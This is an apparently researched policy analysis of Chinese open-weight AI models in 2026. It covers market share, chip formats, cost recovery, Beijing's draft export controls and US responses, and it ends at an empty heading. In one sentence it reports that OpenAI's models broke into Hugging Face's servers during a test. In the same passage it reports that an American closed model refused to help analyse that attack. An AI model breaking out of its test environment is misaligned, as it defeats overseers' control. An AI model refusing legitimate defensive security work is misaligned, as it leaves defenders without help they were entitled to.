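Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from the OpenRouter marketplace to follow 358 versions of open and closed models from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its original share left.

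Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The same developer's newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the researchers modelled substitution. If developers had locked their customers in, most of the lost share should have gone to the same developer's next version.

Zhang and colleagues examined model use within 277 applications to check whether models lose share only because new customers choose something else. A frontier version's share of an application's tokens fell by about 5 percent a week, so existing customers were replacing it too. New frontier versions typically appeared among an application's ten most-used models one week after reaching the marketplace.

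Many applications use only one model at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of OpenRouter applications used two or more models in the last month of its data. Applications could still switch often by replacing one model with another, but the finding suggests that many small applications have no tested alternative ready.

Some users do stay with a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first tried a model and tracked whether they kept using it. About 40 percent of those who started with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models were the first to do certain jobs well, so users built their systems around them.

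DeepSeek's models had no comparably loyal group of users, although some users returned after trying other models. The strongest attachment in the study was therefore to closed American models, which their owners can withdraw at any time.

The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have thoroughly tested a model for their own use to switch more slowly, but they can't measure the difference.

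### Models designed for Chinese chips

A country that downloads a Chinese model can run it on whatever chips it has. If it also buys Chinese chips and builds its software around them, switching to another supplier becomes much more expensive. Critics worry that free models will lead countries to buy the hardware.

In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a number format it said was "designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". To save memory, developers store weights as small, imprecise numbers and multiply each group of them by a shared scale. If the stored numbers are 3 and 5 and the scale is 1/64, the actual weights are about 0.047 and 0.078. DeepSeek's format allows only powers of two as scales, which makes the multiplication simple for a chip.

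A common format gives Chinese chipmakers a clear target to design for, but this one doesn't exclude foreign chips. American companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft adopted the same kind of scale in an industry standard in 2023, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it.

Chipmakers now prepare for important releases. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's new model running on their hardware the day it came out in the spring of 2026. In December TechNode reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and that DeepSeek had published the software it used to do this. Other owners of Ascend chips can therefore copy a working system.

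This removes one of the main reasons to avoid Huawei's chips, which is that popular models may not run well on them. It does not make the models harder to run on other chips. Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. For now, a customer who buys Ascend chips becomes much more dependent on Huawei than on DeepSeek. That could change if Chinese developers began releasing models that ran well only on Chinese chips, but those developers would lose most of their foreign users.

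### The evidence for a factory-data loop

If Luong's second loop works, and data from Chinese factories improve Chinese models, foreign companies might come to depend on China for the best industrial AI because nobody else would have the data.

In Luong's main example, a factory in Guangdong used data from high-definition cameras connected by 5G to improve its AI quality inspections, which reduced equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This shows that AI was useful to the factory, but Luong does not say that an open-weight language model was involved or that the data reached a developer such as Alibaba.

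A factory also has good reason to keep such data from competitors. It can use the data to retrain its own copy of a model, but the next public version of Qwen will benefit only if somebody shares the data. In April 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered" and as a leading bottleneck for Chinese models.

Robotics offers somewhat better evidence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built a robot-control model on a small version of Qwen, and the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data. But American and European companies can also download this data, which limits the advantage it gives China.

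A convincing test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with factory data and one without, on work in factories that supplied none of the data. Luong cites no such test. The loop is plausible, and China's large manufacturing industry would be an advantage if it worked, but there is little evidence yet that it does. The loop also doesn't depend on exports, since a German factory that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data back to Alibaba.

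### How far the Huawei comparison holds

Sharma makes a more careful version of the House chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE. Sharma concedes that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, but thinks it works for everything around them, including data centres, cloud services, training and finance.

In the telecom case, customers relied heavily on credit from Chinese state lenders to buy the equipment. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of such credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but repayment stretched over more than a decade. Ethiopia split its next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

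Qwen is free to download, but a government that wants to run a large model for millions of people needs a data centre, which a Chinese company may offer to build and finance. Huawei launched an Arabic language model together with a new cloud region in Egypt, and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. These arrangements could create dependence much as telecom contracts did. But American companies run similar training schemes, and African national AI projects already rely heavily on American clouds.

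Huawei also gained influence over technical standards. It leads in declared patents on technology that every 5G network must use, so it can seek licence fees even from companies that buy nothing from it. Chinese AI developers have no comparable position. The closest thing to a common standard for sending requests to a model is OpenAI's format. DeepSeek and Moonshot both support it so that customers can switch to them easily, but it also makes it easy for those customers to leave.

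Telecom equipment and AI models differ most in the cost of removal. After six years, the $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment in small American networks was still unfinished. Carriers had to buy new radios and send crews to install them while keeping their networks running. The company in the example above had to spend $132,000 and did not need installation crews. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, which would have been far too short a deadline for telecom equipment. The deadline may also have been realistic because the Pentagon had so few of these models to remove.

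A company may rely on Chinese weights through a supplier without knowing it, because a Chinese model can be harder to detect than a Chinese radio. Cursor's customers could only speculate about where Composer 2 came from until Cursor confirmed that it had built the model partly on Kimi K2.5.

### Dependence on the next release

Sharma argues that countries come to depend on getting the next model rather than on the one they have already downloaded. This is the most plausible form of dependence on open weights. If a country lost access to newer models, its old one would keep working as well as before, but competitors that still had access would gradually get ahead.

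How much users lose by missing new releases depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model version on OpenRouter lost half of its share of programming work in nine weeks and half of its share of role-play in 29 weeks. They detected no decline in translation over the first year. A ministry that uses Qwen to translate documents could probably miss several releases without much harm, but a software company would notice within months.

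Whether users become dependent also depends on who else is releasing models. If Alibaba stopped, users could switch to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Only a decision that applied to all Chinese developers, such as an export restriction, would force users to look outside China. On Raschka's December 2026 figures, losing access to every Chinese model would set back a user who needed downloadable weights by about 84 days of progress, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

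That gap is small enough for most users to tolerate, but it reflects a single American release that came out two days before the measurement. If American companies stopped publishing the weights of strong models, each new Chinese release would become harder to replace, even with no change to the Chinese models or their licences.

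## How a free model earns its cost back, and whether access can be withdrawn

Alibaba has the best chance of any Chinese developer of earning back what it spends on free models, because it also rents out the computers that run them, but its AI losses grew faster than its cloud profits in the year to September 2026. Chinese labs have begun to charge more and tighten some licences, which looks more like an attempt to cover costs than the final stage of a dumping plan. The export controls on AI that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would probably leave most open releases alone, and they could not recall weights that people already have.

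### Giving away one product to sell another

Suppose Alibaba spends $200 million on training a Qwen model and releases the weights, and its cloud business keeps $30 of every extra $100 in sales. To recover the training cost, Alibaba needs about $667 million ($200 million ÷ 0.30) in cloud sales it would not have made without the release.

Many of the model's users will rent computing from Amazon or Microsoft rather than from the developer. If F is the training cost, m is the cloud margin, and s is the developer's share of the extra computing people buy because of the model, the developer breaks even when total spending on that extra computing reaches F/(s × m). Alibaba would need the model to generate $2 billion of extra spending worldwide if it captured a third of it, or $13.3 billion if it captured 5 percent.

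DeepSeek and Moonshot have no cloud business, so for them s is zero. Joe Tsai made a similar point in February 2026, saying that "pure-play model developers" struggle to make money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google that also sell cloud services and applications. Tsai was promoting Alibaba, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

The amount a lab must recover varies widely. Kotasthane and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, which would take less than $1 million of extra cloud revenue to recover. But that figure covers only the reasoning training that DeepSeek added to an existing model. The $200 million estimate could also be too low, because a lab's final training run usually uses less than half of its research computing.

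A developer without a cloud can sell access to its own copy of the model, charge large hosts a licence fee, or keep its best model closed and use the free ones as advertising. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has said that releasing weights doesn't improve the base model but helps the company find customers. Moonshot earns money from those customers only if they use its API or their host pays a fee.

Chips and devices are other possible complements. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60 percent of them served outside customers through Alibaba's cloud, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to energy, reasoning that free models increase the use of AI and therefore demand for power equipment, where China is the leading supplier.

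DeepSeek gets no share of the profit when its models help Huawei sell chips or another company sell solar panels. The Chinese government might still support DeepSeek to benefit the wider economy, but recovering its money through taxes would require very large extra sales. At China's standard corporate tax rate of 25 percent, recovering $200 million would take $800 million of extra profit, or about $2.7 billion of extra sales at a 30 percent margin.

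### Alibaba's cloud profits and AI losses

Alibaba reports its cloud business separately from its AI labs and applications, so outsiders can compare the two. The table uses the results in SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026). Some of the 2025 figures were calculated from the growth rates. Profits are before interest, tax and amortisation.

| Billion yuan | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
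| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud revenue | 39.9 | 61.0 |
| Cloud profit | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Loss of AI labs and applications | −3.4 | −10.5 |
| Cloud, labs and applications combined | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Capital spending, whole company | 31.5 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole company | −21.8 | −34.5 |

Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) shows a cloud margin of 14.5 percent, up from 12 percent in the previous quarter but about half of what the example assumed. At that margin, recovering the cost of a $200 million model would take about $1.4 billion of additional cloud revenue.

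The average margin probably understates the profit from an extra customer. Quarterly cloud revenue rose by 21.1 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) over the year and quarterly profit by 4.8 billion yuan, so Alibaba kept about 23 percent of the extra revenue as profit. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million would have to bring in about $870 million in extra revenue to earn back its cost. If open Qwen models caused about 27 percent of the revenue increase, they would cover that cost in a single quarter.

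Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether its free models brought in cloud customers. The company attributes its growth in outside cloud customers largely to AI products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Revenue from these products reached 17.9 billion yuan (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). But many of these customers might have come for Alibaba's chips and run someone else's model.

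Alibaba's loss in AI labs and applications is much larger than the cost of one model, and it tripled in a year. The company attributes the increase to spending on AI capabilities and on running models for users of its Qwen app. The app is a consumer product that competes with ChatGPT, so only part of the loss comes from developing open models.

Alibaba pays for most of this with the profit from its e-commerce business, which was 38.9 billion yuan in the same quarter. The company also had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, enough to cover cash outflows at September's rate for more than three years. It can therefore keep releasing models for a long time without recovering their cost or getting state help.

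### How the smaller labs pay for their models

Moonshot's recurring revenue had reached an annual rate of $300 million by July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). If half of that pays for inference, the remaining $150 million a year would take 16 months to cover the cost of a $200 million model. But Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 as its flagship after 14 weeks. To recover the cost in that time, with half of revenue still going to inference, it would need about $1.5 billion a year.

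This calculation somewhat understates K3's return, because K3 could still earn money after a newer flagship replaced it, and much of the work on it probably carried over to its successor. A chip shortage also limited Moonshot's revenue in July, when the company had more demand than it could serve. Investors including Alibaba are covering the gap between its costs and revenue for now, and the company was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

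Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai's prospectus reported a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or roughly 12 yuan lost for every yuan of revenue. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, although much of that loss was an accounting change in the value of its preferred shares. About 70 percent of its revenue came from consumer apps, which give it a different kind of product to sell alongside its free models. Both companies' losses had grown since 2024, but these results predate the 2026 surge in demand, so they don't show whether the losses have since shrunk.

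DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, but in March 2025 it released one day's figures for its inference service. The service used $87,072 of chip time and would have brought in $562,027 if every token had been sold at R1's full price. Actual revenue was much lower, because the app was free and many customers paid discounted rates. Even the theoretical profit comes to only $173 million a year. The figures suggest that DeepSeek could charge very little and still cover the cost of inference, although the money for research had to come from elsewhere.

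DeepSeek's money came from its founder at first. Its two funding rounds in 2026 then raised around $23 billion, enough to pay for more than 100 models at $200 million each, so it has little need to recover its training costs soon.

*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, describes the Chinese AI industry's profitability as weak and its open models as a bet on future income from cloud and support services. That description fits most of these companies. It also means that shareholders bear most of the losses and will eventually want the labs to charge more, whether or not Beijing has a plan.

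### Tighter licences, closed flagships and higher prices

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a very permissive licence. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name, but it didn't have to pay. Kimi K3's licence contains a clause for large hosting businesses. The House chairmen cite this kind of term as evidence of cost recovery.

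A fee on hosts would raise significant money for the developer only if the hosts' sales were large. If hosts paid 5 percent of their revenue from a model, they would need to sell $4 billion of access for the developer to recover $200 million.

Developers without a dominant position have used such clauses before. Meta's Llama 2 licence of July 2023 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Alibaba set a similar limit of 100 million users for some of its early Qwen models.

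Alibaba began keeping some of its best models closed before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads. It offered Qwen2.5-Max only through paid access in January 2025 and did the same with Qwen3-Max that September, while continuing to publish the weights of other Qwen models. Moonshot's 12-day delay in releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was a much milder restriction.

Prices for the most capable models have risen. Moonshot's average price for its best model more than tripled between January and October 2026, partly because the October model was much more capable. Costs have risen too. BOFIT reports that China's spending on imported chips rose 58 percent in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume rose only about 8 percent. The average imported chip cost roughly 46 percent more, though some of that increase may reflect better chips.

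### Whether this is recoupment

In the dumping claim, recoupment has to mean that the low prices weakened competition and that the seller can now charge more as a result. If it meant any attempt to earn back an investment, the term would apply to every company that raised its prices after a launch.

Moonshot still faces competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are growing, and from rival Chinese labs, which still publish strong models. Any host with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which limits what Moonshot can charge. Chinese solar makers had far less foreign competition and still failed to keep prices high for long.

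I think the price and licence changes so far are ordinary business. The strongest evidence for recoupment is that Moonshot raised prices and tightened its licence after its models had become popular abroad, but a lab that is losing money and turning customers away would raise prices anyway. Alibaba may be recovering some of its costs by selling cloud services that complement its models, but that doesn't require rivals to fail.

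A return in influence is harder to rule out, since nobody can put a monetary value on it to compare with the cost. By November 2026, American labs had not suffered the damage that Burns would count as a reward.

My view would change if all the leading Chinese labs stopped releasing weights at about the same time and then charged well above cost for access. No single lab could cause this, but the Chinese government might.

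### What Beijing has proposed

In June 2026, Chinese officials began private talks about foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed both open and closed models with Alibaba and other companies. The talks also covered who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and whether leaking a model should be a national security offence.

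Later in July, the Financial Times reported a more specific idea, under which foreigners could no longer download the weights of the most advanced models but could still use them online. That would have suited a strategy of recovering costs, because it would move foreign users from free copies to paid access. But companies reportedly warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, which suggests that they valued foreign adoption more than the chance to charge for every use.

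On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of export controls covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would apply to companies that deploy models overseas if those models contain restricted technology, but not to access through APIs, websites or apps. They would also exclude technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

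The outright bans are fairly narrow. They include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The restriction could matter a great deal for open weights, because a good general programming model can often find vulnerabilities too. If officials read it broadly, it could cover the next flagship model from any of the leading labs.

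Developers need a licence or registration to release a new model openly, because the exemption for public technology doesn't cover a model until it has been released. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open releases as automatic and reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Automatic licences don't block any releases, but they give officials a record of each one and a procedure that they could later make stricter.

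Companies continued to release weights while the draft was open for comment. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December.

### Testing the forecast of restrictions in 2028

Kotasthane and colleagues predict that China will start to restrict its open models in late 2028. They expect partial limits, such as a six-month delay before a model's weights come out or a commercial licence for the most capable models. In their analysis, restriction makes sense for Beijing only after three conditions hold, roughly in this order:

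- **Consolidation.** The market shrinks from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones, which the government can coordinate.
- **Lock-in.** Foreign companies rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped.
- **Saturation.** Closed American labs have lost most of their power to charge high prices, and developers outside China release enough good open models to keep it that way.

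The industry is consolidating, as Kotasthane and colleagues say, but I doubt that withdrawing access depends on it. A government that wants firms to cooperate quietly needs there to be few of them, but it can pass an export rule however many there are, because the rule binds every developer at once. Only a handful of labs make models strong enough for such a rule to matter.

Lock-in is much further away. Kotasthane and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that it would take another 12 to 18 months. They cite the growth of Alibaba's cloud and the number of Qwen derivatives, but accept that neither proves customers are locked in. Users of open models still switch often, and a company that runs Qwen on an American cloud isn't tied to Alibaba's.

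The market is already partly saturated with cheap models. Amazon and Nvidia now publish capable open-weight models, so cheap alternatives would remain if Chinese developers withdrew theirs. But closed American models still take most of the spending on OpenRouter, so their makers have kept considerable pricing power.

The October draft came two years before the forecast date and before lock-in or saturation. This suggests that the three conditions describe when restriction would make commercial sense, and that Beijing is acting at least partly for other reasons. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including by AI that can write and alter malicious software on its own. A security scare could lead to a restriction at any time, even if Alibaba lost customers as a result.

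The draft makes the forecast's date less convincing, because Beijing already has the beginnings of a licensing system and could tighten it well before late 2028 or leave it as it is. The draft doesn't refute the forecast, since simplified licensing for open releases is much milder than a six-month delay.

### What withdrawal could and could not do

If China banned new open-weight releases, users and foreign hosts would keep the models they had already downloaded and lose access only to later ones.

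Kotasthane and colleagues call the time other developers need to fill the gap the "compensation delay". If it lasted only a few months, China would lose its users and gain no leverage. If it lasted 12 to 18 months, they think Beijing could bargain with the countries that had built on Chinese models. The 84 days between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo suggest a short delay.

The real delay could be longer, because losing Chinese releases would slow American developers, who learn from them and sometimes build directly on them. Some American companies may also publish weights mainly to compete with Qwen and Kimi, and they could stop once that competition ended. But a vacant market would appeal to a company such as Nvidia, which sells more chips when good free models exist.

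Even a six-month delay in releasing weights would hurt China. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier. If it had waited until six months after it began selling access, the model would have been about 234 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind in December 2026, so Amazon could have taken the lead in open weights.

A ban would also help the American labs that Chinese models are supposedly meant to harm. Some users would move to Ergo or Nemotron, but those who needed a stronger model would have to pay OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A government that wanted to destroy these labs' profits would be foolish to remove their cheapest competitors while the labs were still growing.

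Beijing could try to reward friendly countries with access that others don't get. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that members of the 29-country AI body Xi Jinping announced in July might receive better terms. This would work for technical help or paid access, which a supplier can limit to particular customers, but badly for weights, because one recipient could share copies with anyone else.

A supplier has much more power over users who pay for online access than over those who download the weights, because it can end an online service in an afternoon. A gradual move from downloads to online access would therefore alarm me more than a sudden ban. Users would have no reason to protest at first, because the newest Chinese models would still be available and perhaps cheap. As their downloaded copies became outdated, more of their work would depend on servers that Beijing could order a company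 to switch off.

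## How the United States and other governments have responded

The United States has mostly tried to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, and it has spent little public money on free alternatives. Discouragement can change what well-known American companies use, but it has much less effect abroad. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave customers abroad a reason to want weights they could keep. Several other governments use both American and Chinese models, and some also pay for models of their own.

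### Restrictions that officials considered

Before Kimi K3 came out, the Trump administration considered four ways to restrict Chinese models and adopted none, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which limits what American companies may supply to a listed organisation. It also drafted rules to use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.

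Liability for breaches could have worked almost like a ban. Suppose a host makes $2 million a year in profit from Kimi, and a breach would cost its customers $300 million. If the host had to cover that loss, a 1 percent annual chance of a breach would cost it an average of $3 million a year, so it would drop the model. Hosts abroad and companies that run the weights on their own machines would carry on as before.

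The Entity List would do much less to stop Americans from using the models. A listing restricts exports to the developer but doesn't prevent anyone from downloading what it publishes (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still releases some of the most popular open models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack because an American closed model had refused to help (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*). A listing can still hurt a lab by making American chips harder to get, but a lab with fewer chips has more reason to let others run its models.

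Bans are easiest to impose in government purchasing, since a government can decide what it buys. Congress, for example, ordered the removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems. Such bans affect private companies only if they also cover contractors.

### Why downloads are hard to ban

A president who wanted to stop downloads would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Stout points out that the act exempts "informational materials", and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Export rules would also do little to stop downloads, because they generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain.

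Just Security suggests that American labs take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. That would probably fail for downloads, because a federal appeals court ruled in a case about dental aligners that the commission's power covers only material things.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a ban would violate free speech rights. Kyle Chan told Open Source For You that a ban could raise First Amendment problems. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are mainly instructions for machines, whereas programmers also use source code to express ideas to one another. If that is right, Congress would have considerable freedom to pass a ban. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to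 sell the app or lose access to American app stores, but that case concerned the app's ownership and the data it collected.

A law on models could work similarly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. Airbnb would obey such a law, but a small company using a renamed derivative of Qwen might not know it was breaking it, and foreign competitors could keep using the cheaper model.

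### Dean Ball's prediction

Dean Ball, who drafted the US AI Action Plan at the White House and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that he suspected the administration would eventually see its best strategy as creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) quotes him as adding that this needed no ban, only agencies willing "to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

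CEPA's *AI Confusion* and it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* both treat the post as advocacy. Ball worded it as a forecast, but calling a strategy the best available comes close to recommending it, and OpenAI would benefit if companies followed the suggestion. However, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models.

Much of what Ball predicted has happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July but had imposed none by mid-November. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory in September, which the House Homeland Security Committee used in its investigation. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose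 Chinese AI use*. Airbnb responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

Public pressure seems to work mainly on companies that voters and members of Congress have heard of, such as Airbnb, which has a brand to protect. Most software developers have no such brand, and Chinese models still led on OpenRouter after four months of warnings.

Stout argues that the strategy Ball described is protectionism without the usual burden of proof. An exporter can challenge anti-dumping duties in court, but nobody can appeal a vague hint that a model may cause legal trouble later. The criticism is fair if the aim is to protect American sales. A warning about a real security flaw doesn't need evidence of low prices, but it should apply equally to American open models with the same flaw.

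| American measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it could change | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban in federal contracts | House committees recommend it | Products that contractors sell to the government | Ordinary commercial use |
| Entity List | Includes Z.ai; a threat to other labs | The developer's supply of American chips | Downloads of published weights |
| Liability for hosts | Shelved | The number of American hosts, and their prices | Foreign hosts and private copies |
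| Public disclosure | Under discussion | Use by well-known brands | Companies that don't know what their suppliers use |
| Ban on downloads | No formal proposal from the administration | Use by large companies and websites | Copies that people already have |

### The industry letter

On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. The companies argue that open models lower costs, prevent customers from being locked into one supplier, and give cyber defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They ask the government to fund computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 230 organisations signed the letter, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

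Many of the companies that support open weights make money when models are free. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Fireworks and Together AI host open models. Their support is good evidence that a ban would be expensive for American companies, but weaker evidence that open weights are safe.

OpenAI also signed the letter. Days earlier, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI's signature is weak evidence against this, because the letter never mentions China and a company could sign it and still support restrictions on Kimi. The start-ups' separate appeal was specifically about Chinese models.

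Anthropic signed neither. According to Just Security, it opposes a general ban on open weights but wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes a narrower rule that would sanction labs for large-scale fraud, such as using fake accounts, but not for distillation itself, because every AI lab uses it. Fedasiuk expects that stopping such fraud would slow Chinese labs but not stop them. The rule would still let Americans use models built without fraud.

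### American open models and who pays for them

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as a way to spread American technology abroad. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes this as a change from the Biden administration's focus on closed models. The plan called for giving researchers and start-ups easier access to computing. It included no budget for open models and left developers to decide what to release.

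In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger model roughly matched o4-mini, a small closed OpenAI model, on reasoning tests. The same month the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for an American lab that would have at least 10,000 of the best chips and train only open models. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million.

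U.S. public funding for open models has been small. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The foundation's share would cover less than half the cost of a $200 million frontier model. The institute's Olmo 3, released that November, performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size that Alibaba had released about seven months earlier. Unlike Alibaba, the institute also published its training data.

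Most of the American response has therefore come from companies that sell other products. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest of their models, though it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Nvidia's Nemotron is popular on OpenRouter. Meta has released Muse Glimmer, and Thinking Machines has released Inkling.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-offs they can't plan around. The leading closed labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute proposes granting it only to labs that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent safety tests.

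This would cost taxpayers very little, but the labs might refuse. A lab with a large lead gives up a lot of income by releasing a strong model, as Habibi's theory predicts, and might be able to share security information without an exemption. The exemption would also need narrow limits, because competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is one reason prices have fallen.

### What the House committees recommended

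The joint House report of November 2026 makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the main ones include an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen separately asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to tell agencies to use their models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

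The bill of materials would probably be the most useful of these, because a contractor can't comply with a ban if it doesn't know which models its suppliers built on. The list would also help companies that willingly use Chinese models but want to know when one has a security flaw. A dishonest supplier could still leave a model off.

The contract ban could also affect software sold to private customers. A company that sells the same software to them and to a federal agency may not want to maintain two versions, so it might remove the Chinese model from both. The ban would have little effect on companies with no federal business.

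Access to federal computers would directly lower developers' training costs. Agency orders would help developers less than the chairmen suggest unless the agencies also paid them, because any hosting company can run a free model and keep the revenue.

These measures would reduce American dependence on China but would not protect the closed labs. A free American model as good as Kimi would take as many sales from Anthropic as Kimi does. Anyone mainly concerned with the closed labs' income therefore has reason to be wary of the American open-weight initiative.

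Congress moved in the same direction in September, advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The administration may be reluctant to go further for now, given that Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping hours before the chairmen made their appeal.

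### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Customers regained access on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis argued that the episode had damaged trust among users worldwide and that this would be hard to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

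The sales figures don't show a large loss. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the next quarter, although the total doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones. Customers may well have kept buying Claude while preparing an alternative, which would barely affect revenue at first.

A tested backup would be a sensible precaution. If a foreign company lost $100,000 for every day its AI system was down, a 19-day withdrawal would cost it $1.9 million. A backup costing $132,000, as in the earlier example of replacing a model, would be worth having if the chance of such a withdrawal were above about 7 percent a year. After June 2026, a company could reasonably think the chance was that high.

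American open models such as gpt-oss and Nemotron can also serve as backups, and downloaded copies would have kept working in June. But the best open models that month came from China, so the American order made Chinese weights more attractive just as other officials were warning companies against them.

### How other countries hedge

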